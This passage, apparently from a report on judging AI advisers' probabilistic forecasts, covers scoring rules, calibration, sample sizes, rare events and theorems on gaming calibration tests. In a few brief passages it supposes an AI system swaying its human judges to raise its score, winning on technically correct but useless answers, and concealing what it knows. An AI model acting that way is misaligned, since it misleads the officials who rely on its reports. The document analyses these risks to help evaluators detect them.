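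Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved spaces. The model had to choose conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. It then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. The researchers dropped 13 problems that someone had already solved or that turned out to be badly stated, leaving 87.

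The model's average forecast was 62%, but it solved 9 of the 87, about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. A constant forecast of 10% would have scored 0.093.

The forecasts were still of some use for deciding which problems to try first. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one has a 71% chance of having the higher forecast. But the model solved only nine problems, and several of the solutions rested on the same ideas. Khaitan and colleagues also couldn't show that the model had put equal effort into every problem, so it may have solved more of those with high forecasts partly because it spent longer on them.

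The model made these forecasts about solving a problem before attempting it. Confidence in a finished argument might be better calibrated. To measure that, the ministry would have to ask the system how confident it is after it has written the argument and before any referee has read it. The model's errors suggest some caution, though, because it repeatedly mistook a promising simplification for a full proof. It gave itself an 85% chance of solving one conjecture, but only reduced the problem to two simpler conditions that it could not establish.

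Two of its answers failed in a different way. One conjecture was that any surface satisfying a certain equation must have a simple shape, for all but a small range of values of a number *a*. The researchers' wording allowed *a* to be zero, which turns the equation into 0 = 0. Every surface satisfies that, so a counterexample was easy to find. In the other case, the wording left out a technical condition, and the model's counterexample violated it. Both answers were correct for the question as written and passed a formal proof checker, but Khaitan and colleagues counted neither as a success because neither addressed the problem mathematicians cared about.

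Mathematicians write more precisely than almost anybody, yet two in a hundred problems still received an answer that was technically correct but useless. A claim in a policy memo leaves far more room for such answers.

### Judges who are wrong

If the ministry scores a system on panel verdicts, the system does best by predicting those verdicts, including the mistaken ones. Suppose an argument is unsound but so well put that 70% of panels would accept it. A system that detects the flaw and answers 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.63, while one that answers 70% has an expected score of 0.21 (lower is better). The 70% is an accurate forecast of the panel's verdict, but the official would be wrong to read it as a 70% chance that the argument is sound.

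Data from Evans and colleagues illustrate the gap. For comparison, they included an imaginary predictor that knew whether every statement was true and assumed that people would reach the truth with full confidence. On the political statements, its error was 0.242, far worse than the 0.137 for always predicting 50%. A version that also knew how confident people usually are had an error of 0.112. Knowing the truth helped a lot in predicting the judges, but only when combined with knowing how far they fall short of it.

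The problem is worse if the forecaster also supplies what the judges read. Before giving her verdicts, Van Nostrand read the sources and arguments from the forecasters' comments, with their opinions removed. She saw the full comments and forecasts only afterwards, and they never changed her mind. Even so, *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* acknowledges that this arrangement could make forecasts partly self-fulfilling. A persuasive AI system could raise its score by swaying the judges instead of researching the question.

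The usual reply is to get better judges. Suppose a panel reaches the right verdict with probability *r*, whether or not the argument is sound, and the system privately gives the argument a probability *p* of being sound. Its best forecast that the panel will uphold the argument is

f = r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p).

If p is 0.9, the forecast f is 0.58 with a panel that is right 60% of the time and 0.82 with one that is right 90% of the time. With a panel no better than chance, f is 0.5 whatever the system believes. So the better the judges, the more the official can learn about the argument from a forecast of their verdict. She could calculate p from f if she knew the panel's accuracy r, but nobody knows r for conceptual questions. The formula also assumes that only an argument's soundness affects the panel's verdict, while the main worry is about arguments that are persuasive but unsound.

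The ministry could partly address that worry by combining two suggestions from the Foretold team: asking forecasters for their own opinion as well as their prediction of the judge's verdict, and scoring judges on how well they predict their own verdicts after more research. A quick panel would judge a random tenth of the claims, and a slower panel, with more time and hired critics, would rejudge a random few of those. If the system gives a 70% chance that the quick panel will accept an argument but only a 20% chance that the slow panel will, the official learns that the argument may be persuasive but wrong. Scoring the system against the slow panel's verdicts would reward it for giving such warnings.

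This works for errors that more study can find. Van Nostrand had sources to look up, so another hour could turn up a fact that changed her mind, but a panel on a philosophical question may only have the same arguments to reconsider. Carlsmith gives persistent disagreement as a reason for pessimism about conceptual research, and that reason applies to slow panels too.

### The dispute about averaging

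The official applies all of this to the memo's claim about averaging. She appoints five specialists, gives them a month, and writes down that the claim stands if at least three uphold it. The system forecasts an 80% chance that at least three will.

She also asks what the claim implies for other disasters. Records of floods and earthquakes go back centuries. If a few extreme events do most of the damage, average damage over a forty-year stretch should usually be lower than the average for the whole record. A disaster that strikes once a century on average will be missing from about two thirds of such stretches (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). The system predicts how many stretches will be below the full-record average, and a statistician can check the prediction within weeks by counting them.

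When she asks whether the argument will survive its critics, the system answers 85%. Then she notices that the critics would average over forty years and add a margin for worse events, rather than use a plain average. The system could therefore win by refuting a method nobody had proposed. She rewrites the claim to say that the ministry would choose the wrong project even with the critics' margin, and the system's forecast drops to 60%.

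Suppose the count matches the system's prediction. The critics can accept it and answer that pandemics differ from earthquakes because medicine has changed what a new virus can do, so records from before vaccines may be a poor guide to the next forty years. Suppose the panel then upholds the rewritten claim by three votes to two. The two dissenters agree with the others about the floods and the arithmetic. They object to basing a decision on the probability of an event nobody has seen, when honest estimates differ by a factor of ten. The other three reply that the ministry has to act on some estimate, and that leaving the event out amounts to estimating its probability as zero.

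The panel would get no new data on that point in another month. A panel with one more actuary and one fewer epidemiologist might have voted the other way. Even if a system could predict both votes perfectly, its predictions would not have shown the official which vote to follow.

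## Scoring forecasts and how many it takes to tell skill from luck

Once the official's questions have resolved, she can work out the system's Brier score in a minute from its probabilities and the outcomes, coded as ones and zeros. It is harder to judge whether the score is good, and harder still to tell whether it reflects skill or luck.

### Why honest forecasts get the best expected score

Suppose the system believes that an event has probability *p* but writes down *q*. If the event happens, its score is (1 − q)², and if not, q². Its expected score is therefore

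p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The system cannot change the last term. The term before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the system gets its best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability it believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. A system that believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if it says so and 0.25 if it exaggerates to 90%.

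Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the ministry used the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. A system that believes an event is 70% likely would then expect a gap of 0.42 if it said 70% and only 0.30 if it said 100%, so it would get a better score by always claiming to be certain.

Even specialists can misjudge whether a scoring rule is proper. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed a "Brier Index", defined as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always answering 50% earns an index of 50%, and perfect foresight earns 100%. They first wrote that the index was proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. Readers pointed out the mistake. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, so it rewards false certainty.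 The problem shrinks quickly as questions are added, and with ten independent questions the forecast with the best expected score is very close to what the forecaster actually believes.

Prizes can undo a proper score in the same way. The mathematician Niall MacKay describes his department's football prediction tournaments in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025). He was leading near the end of the first one, so he protected his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. Players just behind a leader have an incentive to gamble instead. A ministry that promised its next contract to the AI supplier with the best score would create both incentives. MacKay recommends making any reward proportional to the score and collecting all the forecasts in advance.

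### Confident errors and tiny probabilities

The logarithmic score, which the Foretold team used, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, since the expected score, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is highest when q equals p. Its main difference from the Brier score is that it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
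|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | minus infinity |

The Brier score barely distinguishes between the bottom three rows. This hardly matters for most policy questions, but it does for disasters. Suppose an accident has a true probability of one in a thousand, and a forecaster says one in a million. Over many such questions, the error makes his average Brier score worse by about 0.000001 and his average logarithmic score worse by about 0.006.

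Under logarithmic scoring, a single forecast of zero can ruin an entire record if the event happens. MacKay's department switched to logarithmic scores after 2014, and some players who forecast with complete certainty near the end finished on minus infinity. The usual remedy is to forbid forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. Mistakes in resolving questions, like those Bosse and colleagues found in their automated system, also do more damage, because each one could severely worsen the score of an adviser who was confident and correct.

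### Calibration error and discrimination

The Brier score is easier to take apart, which makes it more useful for finding out what an adviser is good at. An analyst first groups the forecasts by stated probability. Then

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination.

Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of events that happened, so it depends only on the questions. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group and how often its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and *b*. Both averages give larger groups more weight.

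Suppose the system gives ten events an 80% chance and seven of them happen, and it gives ten others a 20% chance and three of them happen. Half of the twenty events happened, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The frequency in each group differs from the stated probability by 0.1, so calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. Each group's frequency also differs from the overall frequency of 0.5 by 0.2, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. The score is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.22.

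A rival that answered 50% to all twenty questions would have no calibration error, but it would also have no discrimination and would score 0.25. Anyone who knows the base rate can be perfectly calibrated this way without knowing anything about the individual questions, and the ministry could not use the answers to tell a likely event from an unlikely one.

Poor calibration is also easier for a client to correct than poor discrimination. If the official learned from a long record that events the system rates at 80% happen 70% of the time, and those it rates at 20% happen 30% of the time, she could substitute those frequencies herself and lower the score to 0.21. This substitution can't improve discrimination, because that requires knowing which events are more likely.

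But twenty forecasts are far too few to justify the correction. Even if an adviser's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time in the long run, there is about a 32% chance that seven or fewer of any given ten will. Also, few advisers use only two probabilities, so the analyst usually has to group nearby ones, which makes the decomposition approximate.

### Baselines and difficulty

The score of 0.25 from always answering 50% can be very easy to beat. In a dry place where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every day scores 0.09 without knowing anything about that day's weather. MacKay uses this case to show why scores from different sets of events are hard to compare. A score of 0.20 in a place where it rains on half the days shows more skill than 0.09 in the dry place.

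Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, therefore compared language models with a constant forecast equal to the base rate. They took 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and gave the models only each question's text. On the later half of the questions, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, which is better than 0.25 but worse than the base rate's 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The base-rate forecast had a slight advantage because they calculated it from the outcomes of the same questions.

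A market price or the median of a crowd's forecasts is a harder baseline to beat, because it reflects what many people know. An adviser that only matches it may still be accurate, but the ministry could have looked up that forecast for free.

When two advisers answer the same questions, the official can compare them by subtracting one's score from the other's on each question and averaging the differences. In this paired comparison, questions that were hard for both add little noise. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives the example of a forecaster who is always 1% closer to the truth than a rival. A paired comparison can detect that lead, even though separate error bars around the two averages would probably overlap.

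Advisers often answer different questions, sometimes because they choose which ones to answer, so comparing their raw scores can mislead. Suppose lower scores are better, and one system scores 0.10 on questions where a crowd scored 0.08, while another scores 0.20 on questions where the crowd scored 0.24. The first has the better raw score, but it did 0.02 worse than the crowd, and the second did 0.04 better. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) adjusts for this by subtracting the score of the crowd's median forecast at the time.

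Where no crowd forecast exists, researchers can estimate skill and difficulty together. They give each forecaster a skill number and each question a difficulty number, chosen so that the sums of the two best fit the observed scores. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running test of language models, uses this method for questions it generates from public statistics. For questions from betting and forecasting sites, it uses market prices instead.

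Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports that the institute tested its adjustment on simulated forecasters. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, against 0.64 for raw Brier scores. However, the adjustment depends on forecasters having enough questions in common. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in their comparison shared no questions. The two are compared only through other models that shared questions with each. Good Judgment makes the same criticism in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, though the company has an interest in the matter because it sells forecasts by superforecasters.

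Subtracting the market's score can also favour forecasters who get harder questions. Dominus found that when a question was harder for the market, the average forecaster's score worsened by only about two thirds as much as the market's. Forecasters therefore look better against the market on such questions without being more skilful. MacKay concludes that scores on different sets of events cannot be compared fairly. A ministry choosing between two systems would find it simpler to ask both the same questions.

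### How many questions it takes

Suppose the official does this, and one system is truly better by 0.02, roughly the gap between superforecasters and the best language model on ForecastBench in autumn 2025. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real, and at most a 5% chance of announcing a gap if there is none.

She also needs to know how much the paired difference varies from one question to the next. If the systems give probabilities *a* and *b* to an event whose true probability is *p*, the standard deviation of the difference is 2|a − b|√(p(1 − p)). When the event is a toss-up, that is simply the distance between the two forecasts. So if the systems typically disagree by 15 percentage points on fairly open questions, the standard deviation is about 0.15, and the number of questions she needs is

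n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.02² ≈ 440.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gets 348 from the same assumptions because it tests only whether a forecaster beats a baseline, not whether the forecaster does worse. To detect a gap half as large, the official would need four times as many questions.

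Testing two systems on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed to compare them. A calibrated forecaster who always says 80% or 20% gets a Brier score of 0.04 four times out of five and 0.64 otherwise, a standard deviation of 0.24. Comparing two such systems on separate sets of questions would take about 2,260 questions for each.

The sewage memo yielded about a dozen forecast questions. With twelve questions, the smallest gap in average score that the ministry can reliably detect between two systems is 0.12, about the difference between a very good forecaster and somebody who always says 50%. If the true gap is 0.02, the worse system will come out ahead about a third of the time with twelve questions and about 9% of the time with 100. So the ministry has to rely mostly on the systems' forecasts about other subjects.

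Real comparisons have the same limit. Li and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 on more than 1,100 questions that both had answered. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.004 worse, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Picking a winner from a large field is harder than comparing two systems. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated 300 forecasters answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the very best never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the true probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. Less accurate forecasters strayed further from those probabilities, and with so many of them, a few happened to err toward the actual outcomes.

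This result depends on some forecasters being almost perfect. When Aldous made everybody less accurate, the winner tended to be one of the better forecasters, though not reliably one of the top few. He also assumed that forecasters make independent errors, but people who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction. MacKay won his first tournament, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002, and concludes that he probably got lucky.

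Dominus found the same problem on ForecastBench. Of 527 entries, 437 scored significantly worse than the market price. Two of the other 90 scored significantly better, which is about as many as chance would produce if none of the 90 had a real advantage over the market. Other people had already singled out both, which is a reason to take them more seriously. A ministry that chooses the top scorer from a long list should test it again on new questions before trusting its lead.

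All these numbers assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the official reaches 440 by asking the same 44 questions about each of ten districts. If the system fails to predict a measles epidemic in one district, it will probably miss it in the others too. If the score differences for the same question have a correlation of 0.3 across districts, each set of ten counts as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 2.7 independent questions, and the whole list counts as about 119.

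Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how large this effect can be in ordinary tests of language models. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, as if the test had only about a thousand independent questions. Analysts seem to underestimate such noise often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

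### Events too rare to score

The memo's most important probabilities are the hardest to check because they are small. Suppose an adviser gives a disaster a 1% chance in each trial, and it never happens. If the adviser is right, the chance of no disaster in *n* independent trials is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. The official therefore needs 299 trials without a disaster before she can reject the 1% estimate at the usual 5% level. For a probability of one in a thousand, she would need about 3,000.

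If each trial is a year, this takes too long to be practical. Even 98 years without a severe pandemic would not be enough to reject the 3% annual probability that she took from the memo's reasoning. Counting several countries separately would add little evidence, because a pandemic in one soon spreads to the others.

Over a short period, the worse forecaster can have the better record. The forecaster Nuño Sempere makes this point in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. In a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year, one arrives every fifty years on average. Until it does, people who say "no change" have a better record than people who say 2%. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the 2% forecaster gets 0.0004 for each quiet year and the other gets 0. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is 82%, so a ministry that reviewed its advisers after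 a decade would most likely prefer the one who had ignored the risk.

When the pandemic comes, the forecaster who said 2% gets a Brier score of 0.96 for that year and the one who said 0% gets 1, where lower is better. This difference outweighs the lead the 0% forecaster built up over 98 quiet years, but by then the ministry has already acted on the worse advice. Under the logarithmic score, the 0% forecast would receive an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts could offset.

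MacKay describes a scoring rule designed for earthquakes. A forecaster who gives an earthquake probability q scores 1 − q every time, plus ln q, which is negative, if an earthquake strikes. Raising a forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the first part of the score by about 0.1 every time, but reduces the extra penalty when an earthquake strikes from 13.8 to 2.3. The rule is proper, so it rewards honest forecasts of rare events, but evaluators still have to wait for an earthquake to find out who was right.

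The official could instead pool the system's 1% forecasts on unrelated subjects, such as bank failures, bridge collapses and upset election results. About three in 300 should come true. If none do, she has some evidence that the system's 1% forecasts are too high on average. She still would not know whether 1% was right for a pandemic.

Another approach is to test the adviser on rates that people can measure. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, wanted estimates of risks such as the chance that a cyberattack succeeds. A single success or failure is compatible with almost any such probability. They had panels of language models estimate how often an AI agent would succeed on published hacking tests, given the other agents' success rates. With the two most advanced models, the estimates were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for predicting the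 other agents' average.

These panels had closely related cases to work from. On one test, the largest error came when the agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, so the panel had to extrapolate. Estimating the chance of a pandemic worse than any on record requires the same kind of extrapolation.

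## Why passing a calibration test does not prove knowledge

An adviser can be perfectly calibrated just by repeating the base rate, and it can pass a calibration test without knowing even that. Since the 1990s, economists have studied forecasters who know nothing about the events and only want to pass the test, and have found them very hard to detect.

### Calibration from bookkeeping alone

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster states the chance of rain each day, and her opponent decides whether it rains. If she follows a fixed rule, he can make it rain exactly when her forecast is below 50%, so her forecasts will be badly calibrated. But if she chooses between forecasts at random, she can make her calibration error as small as she likes over a long enough run, whatever he does. Hart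 (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that journals repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true".

The trick is to make new errors offset old ones. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple version. The forecaster uses only round numbers, and for each one she tracks the gap between the rainy days that followed it and the number there should have been. Suppose two neighbouring forecasts have these records:

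| Forecast | Times used | Rainy days expected | Rainy days seen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 18 | −2 |

Today she says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, because those weights make the gaps cancel: 1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 2 = 0. If she says 40%, the first gap changes from 4 to 4.6 if it rains or 3.6 if it stays dry. If she says 50%, the second gap changes from −2 to −1.5 if it rains or −2.5 if it stays dry. The sum of the squared gaps is now 20, and its expected value rises only to 20.6 if it rains or 20.5 if it stays dry, so the rainmaker gains very little either way. If she had simply said 40%, rain would have raised the sum to 25.2.

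If some forecast has a gap of exactly zero, she uses it. Otherwise, she can always find two neighbouring forecasts whose gaps have opposite signs. Over a long run the errors nearly average out, and a finer grid of forecasts makes the remaining error smaller.

The procedure uses no information about the weather, so it would work just as well on a mixture of questions about influenza, elections and bridge collapses, provided the forecaster learns each outcome before she makes the next forecast. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because she is repairing her past record. It may take many forecasts, though. Hart shows that *N*³ forecasts are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/*N*, which means 1,000 forecasts for an error of 10 percentage points and 8,000 for 5.

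Calibration also doesn't measure discrimination, the ability to distinguish occasions when an event will happen from occasions when it won't. Foster and Hart (2023) point out that if it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is as well calibrated as one who correctly alternates between 100% and 0%.

A tester could look for patterns that a forecaster missed. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) give the example of weather that alternates between two dry days and two wet days. A constant forecast of 50% matches the frequency of rain on even days and on odd days, but it always rains after two dry days, so checking those days shows that the forecaster missed the pattern. But a cleverer forecaster can prepare for such checks. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that some randomised strategy eventually passes all the checks of this kind that a computer program could carry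 out.

### Why other finite tests fail too

Other tests have the same problem as calibration tests. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) covers every test that passes or fails a forecaster based on a finite series of forecasts and outcomes. Suppose such a test passes a true expert, who reports the real probability each day, at least 95% of the time, whatever process produces the weather. Then a forecaster who knows nothing can use a randomized strategy that also passes at least 95% of the time, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

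Very short tests show why. A one-day test has to pass a forecast of 50% whether or not it rains, because otherwise it would fail a true expert at least half the time when the chance of rain really is 50%. An ignorant forecaster can therefore pass by saying 50%. A five-day test can fail someone who says 50% every day and sees rain every day, because a true expert would see that only about 3% of the time if each day's chance is 50%. Always saying 50% then no longer guarantees a pass, and the ignorant forecaster may have to randomise forecasts.

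The general proof rests on the minimax theorem, a result about games between two opponents. Suppose the rainmaker had to announce his method in advance, including any dice he planned to roll. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain each day and report it. She would be a true expert, so the test would have to pass her. She therefore has a good reply to every method he might announce. Under the minimax theorem, a player who may randomise can guarantee as good a result by choosing first as by replying to an announced strategy. So the forecaster has a single random strategy that would pass the test against any rainmaker, even one who announces nothing.

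Picking his method at random doesn't help the rainmaker. Suppose he tosses a coin to choose between a climate with a 90% chance of rain every day and one with a 10% chance. The forecaster can say 50% on the first day and, if it rains, 82% on the second. Those are the correct probabilities for the coin toss and the climate combined, so the test must pass them too. Foster and Vohra suggest in their survey that this may be the deeper reason for the theorem.

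### What the theorem assumes

The tester chooses the test first, and the forecaster knows it when she picks her strategy. An opponent may then choose the worst possible outcomes for that strategy, but they cannot depend on a random choice she hasn't yet made public. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the usual opponent in this literature as one who sees everything the forecaster does except her randomisation. If he also saw today's forecast before choosing today's weather, he could make it rain whenever she said less than 50%.

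Keeping the test secret doesn't stop a forecaster from passing without knowledge. She can treat the secret test as a random draw from tests she knows, and a mixture of tests that true experts pass is itself a test that true experts pass.

The tester sees one forecaster's forecasts and the outcomes, but not what she would have forecast if events had gone differently. He doesn't know which weather processes are more likely than others, so the test must pass a true expert under any process, including one that changes completely halfway through. The theorem puts no limit on how much computing the forecaster does, and it proves that a strategy exists without giving a way to find it.

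Waiting longer is no escape. Shmaya proved in 2008 that even a test with an infinite record can be gamed if it uses only the forecasts made and the outcomes. (His proof covers all "Borel" tests, a class broad enough to include any test somebody is likely to propose.)

A proper score, such as the Brier score, doesn't prove knowledge either, because a tester who doesn't know how predictable the events are can't tell whether a score of 0.25 is good. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate a single forecaster.

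### Asking for the whole theory in advance

In *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, Dekel and Feinberg (2005) require the expert to state a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every possible history. Their test assigns each theory a set of outcome sequences that is certain to contain the actual sequence if the theory is right, and the theory fails if the actual sequence is outside that set. For the theory that it rains independently each day with a 30% chance, the set could be all sequences in which the long-run share of rainy days is 30%. A wrong theory is certain to fail unless the true process is in a "small" set of processes.

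"Small" is a technical term here, meaning roughly that the set is full of holes everywhere, not that it is improbable. The distinction matters because Olszewski and Sandroni showed that a random choice of theories could still pass a test of this kind. Dekel and Feinberg then proposed a version that no random strategy can be sure of passing, but their proof that it exists assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that standard mathematics can neither prove nor refute.

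With these tests, a tester who accepts a small risk of rejecting a true theory can reject a theory after finitely many days, but can never declare that a theory has passed. Exposing an ignorant forecaster may also take an extremely long time. An AI system might make the first step easier, since a ministry could ask copies of it for forecasts under histories that never happened, but the ministry would still have to wait for the outcomes.

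### Comparing two experts

Adding a second expert can make the test work if one of the two knows the truth. In the rainmaker example, a coin toss chooses between a wet and a dry climate. On the first day, the ignorant forecaster says 50%, but an expert who knows that the coin chose the wet climate says 90%. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) explain that Sandroni's argument fails when this expert is present, because the coin toss and the climate are no longer equivalent to a single process for everyone.

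In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, the tester starts with even odds on which of two experts is informed. Each day, the tester multiplies the odds on the first expert by the probability that expert gave to what happened, divided by the probability the second gave. If the first always gives rain a 90% chance and the second always gives it 50%, a rainy day multiplies the odds on the first by 1.8 and a dry day multiplies them by 0.2. After nine rainy days and one dry day, the odds are about 40 to 1 in favor of the first. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that such a test can reach any desired reliability within a fixed number of days.

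Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, check each expert's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% passes a calibration test when tested alone. But she fails when tested alongside a rival who says 100% for every rainy day and 0% for every dry day, because her 50% doesn't match how often it rains in either group of days.

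Both methods need somebody who is informed. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that several ignorant forecasters can each pass any comparison that always picks out a true expert when there is one, even without coordinating. Feinberg and Stewart have a variant that ignorant forecasters can't all pass at once, but it fails some true experts.

The rivals' forecasts also have to stay hidden. A copier who knows nothing about the events can outscore an informed rival if she sees his forecasts and the past outcomes, because she can correct his calibration, just as the official could correct the system's. Foster and Hart named this "calibeating" and showed that it can remove all of a rival's calibration error while keeping his discrimination.

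*Proper Calibeating* (2026), Foster and Hart's latest extension, examines whether changing the scoring rule would stop this kind of copying. Ordinary calibration carries over to every bounded proper score, a class that excludes the logarithmic score. Calibeating doesn't always carry over, and they construct a case in which a forecaster calibeats a rival on the Brier score but not on another proper score. However, the copier's simple method works for all proper scores whose penalties change smoothly enough with the forecast. It replaces each of the rival's forecasts with how often events he gave that forecast have happened so far. So sealed forecasts would protect a ministry better than an unusual scoring rule would.

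### Limiting the strategist's computing power

A strategy for passing a test without knowledge may exist but be too hard to compute. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving very hard problems. In one version, wet and dry days represent the ones and zeros of a large number, followed by those of its factors. The test fails any forecaster who didn't give the correct factors a high probability. The tester can check the factors by multiplying them, but a forecaster who doesn't know the process generating the weather would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

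Weather outcomes don't normally encode factors, so this result mainly proves that such tests are possible. It also doesn't protect calibration tests from gaming. *Expressible inspections* (2013) notes that researchers already have fast strategies for gaming every one of them, and using the table of gaps above takes only simple arithmetic. In *Can theories be tested?*, Chung, Lui and Pass narrow this way out further with an impossibility result for cases where an efficient algorithm produces the outcomes.

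### Ruling out some processes

The tester can also use what he knows about the world. If he is sure that rain is independent from day to day and has the same unknown chance each day, Dekel and Feinberg's test becomes perfect in the long run. The expert names the chance, and the tester compares it with the share of rainy days. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) needs a weaker assumption, that an expert could learn the process from data and would eventually know enough to make sharp predictions about future frequencies. The expert names the date by which she will be ready, and the tester checks the predictions she makes then. A true expert passes this test, and an ignorant one can't pass by gaming it.

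Suppose a ministry asks a system a hundred questions at once and collects all the answers before any outcome is known. The system then can't pass by adjusting later forecasts to offset past errors. Without any idea of the base rate, it couldn't be calibrated both if all hundred events happened and if none did. But this test can fail a true expert if the questions are related. If a single drought, with an even chance of arriving, would cause all hundred events, an expert would rightly answer 50% to every question and look badly miscalibrated whether or not the drought came. The ministry can trust the result only if it knows that the questions are mostly unrelated.

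### What a record can still show

These theorems describe a tester in an unusually weak position. The official at the health ministry, by contrast, knows roughly how often measles breaks out and that most large projects open late. She can compare the system's forecasts with those base rates, with a market price or with another system's forecasts. She doesn't need to prove that the system knows the true probabilities. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* points out that the testing literature doesn't explain how anyone benefits from learning whether an expert is informed. The ministry benefits if the forecasts lead to better decisions than it would have made without them.

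Calibration can make forecasts easier to use even when it comes from bookkeeping rather than knowledge. Foster and Hart give the example of a traveller who hears a forecast in an unfamiliar city. If she knows that the local forecasts are calibrated, she can unpack her umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 70%, without first studying how the local forecasters use their numbers. But if it rains every other day, a forecast of 50% every day is calibrated, and she would leave her umbrella packed and get wet half the time.

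A client also learns more when a forecaster fails a calibration test than when she passes one. Foster and Vohra quote Tetlock's finding that optimistic pundits gave a 65% chance to rosy ten-year scenarios, of which 15% came true, while pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones, of which 12% came true. A forecaster who could have fixed her record with simple arithmetic but didn't is probably unreliable.

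If the system that wrote the sewage memo is well calibrated, the official can take its numbers roughly at face value, but she has learned very little about whether it understands outbreaks. She would have much better evidence of that if it also beat a good market and a team of epidemiologists on the same questions, with everyone's forecasts sealed, because the bookkeeping trick does not make a forecaster more accurate than informed rivals. (The system could still be concealing what it knows on other questions, which is a separate problem.) For the chance of a pandemic worse than any on record, she may not be able to find an informed rival, and a comparison between two systems that are both guessing would still put one of them ahead.

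## What can be checked before the outcome is known

The tests in the last two sections all need outcomes, and the influenza forecast in the sewage memo won't have one until the end of 2029. Until then, the official can still check whether the system's forecasts are consistent with each other, whether other good forecasters would give similar numbers, and whether its reasoning resembles that of accurate forecasters. She can also ask it to estimate things someone has already measured. Each check uses a substitute for the outcome that is available sooner, and it is useful only if that substitute tends to agree with the truth.

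### Forecasts that contradict each other

The system gave a 0.6 chance that the sewage network will catch the next serious pathogen before the clinics do, and a 0.5 chance that the ministry will act within a week if that happens. Suppose the official asks in a fresh conversation how likely both are, and the system says 0.4. To be consistent with its earlier answers, it should have said 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

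If the system had to bet at its own odds, she could take its money without knowing anything about pathogens. She makes three bets with it:

- She sells it a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if both things happen.
- She bets 50 cents at even odds that the ministry will act in time. If the network doesn't catch the pathogen first, this bet is off.
- She buys a ticket for 30 cents that pays 50 cents if the network catches the pathogen first.

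| What happens | Ticket sold | Bet on the ministry | Ticket bought | Her total |
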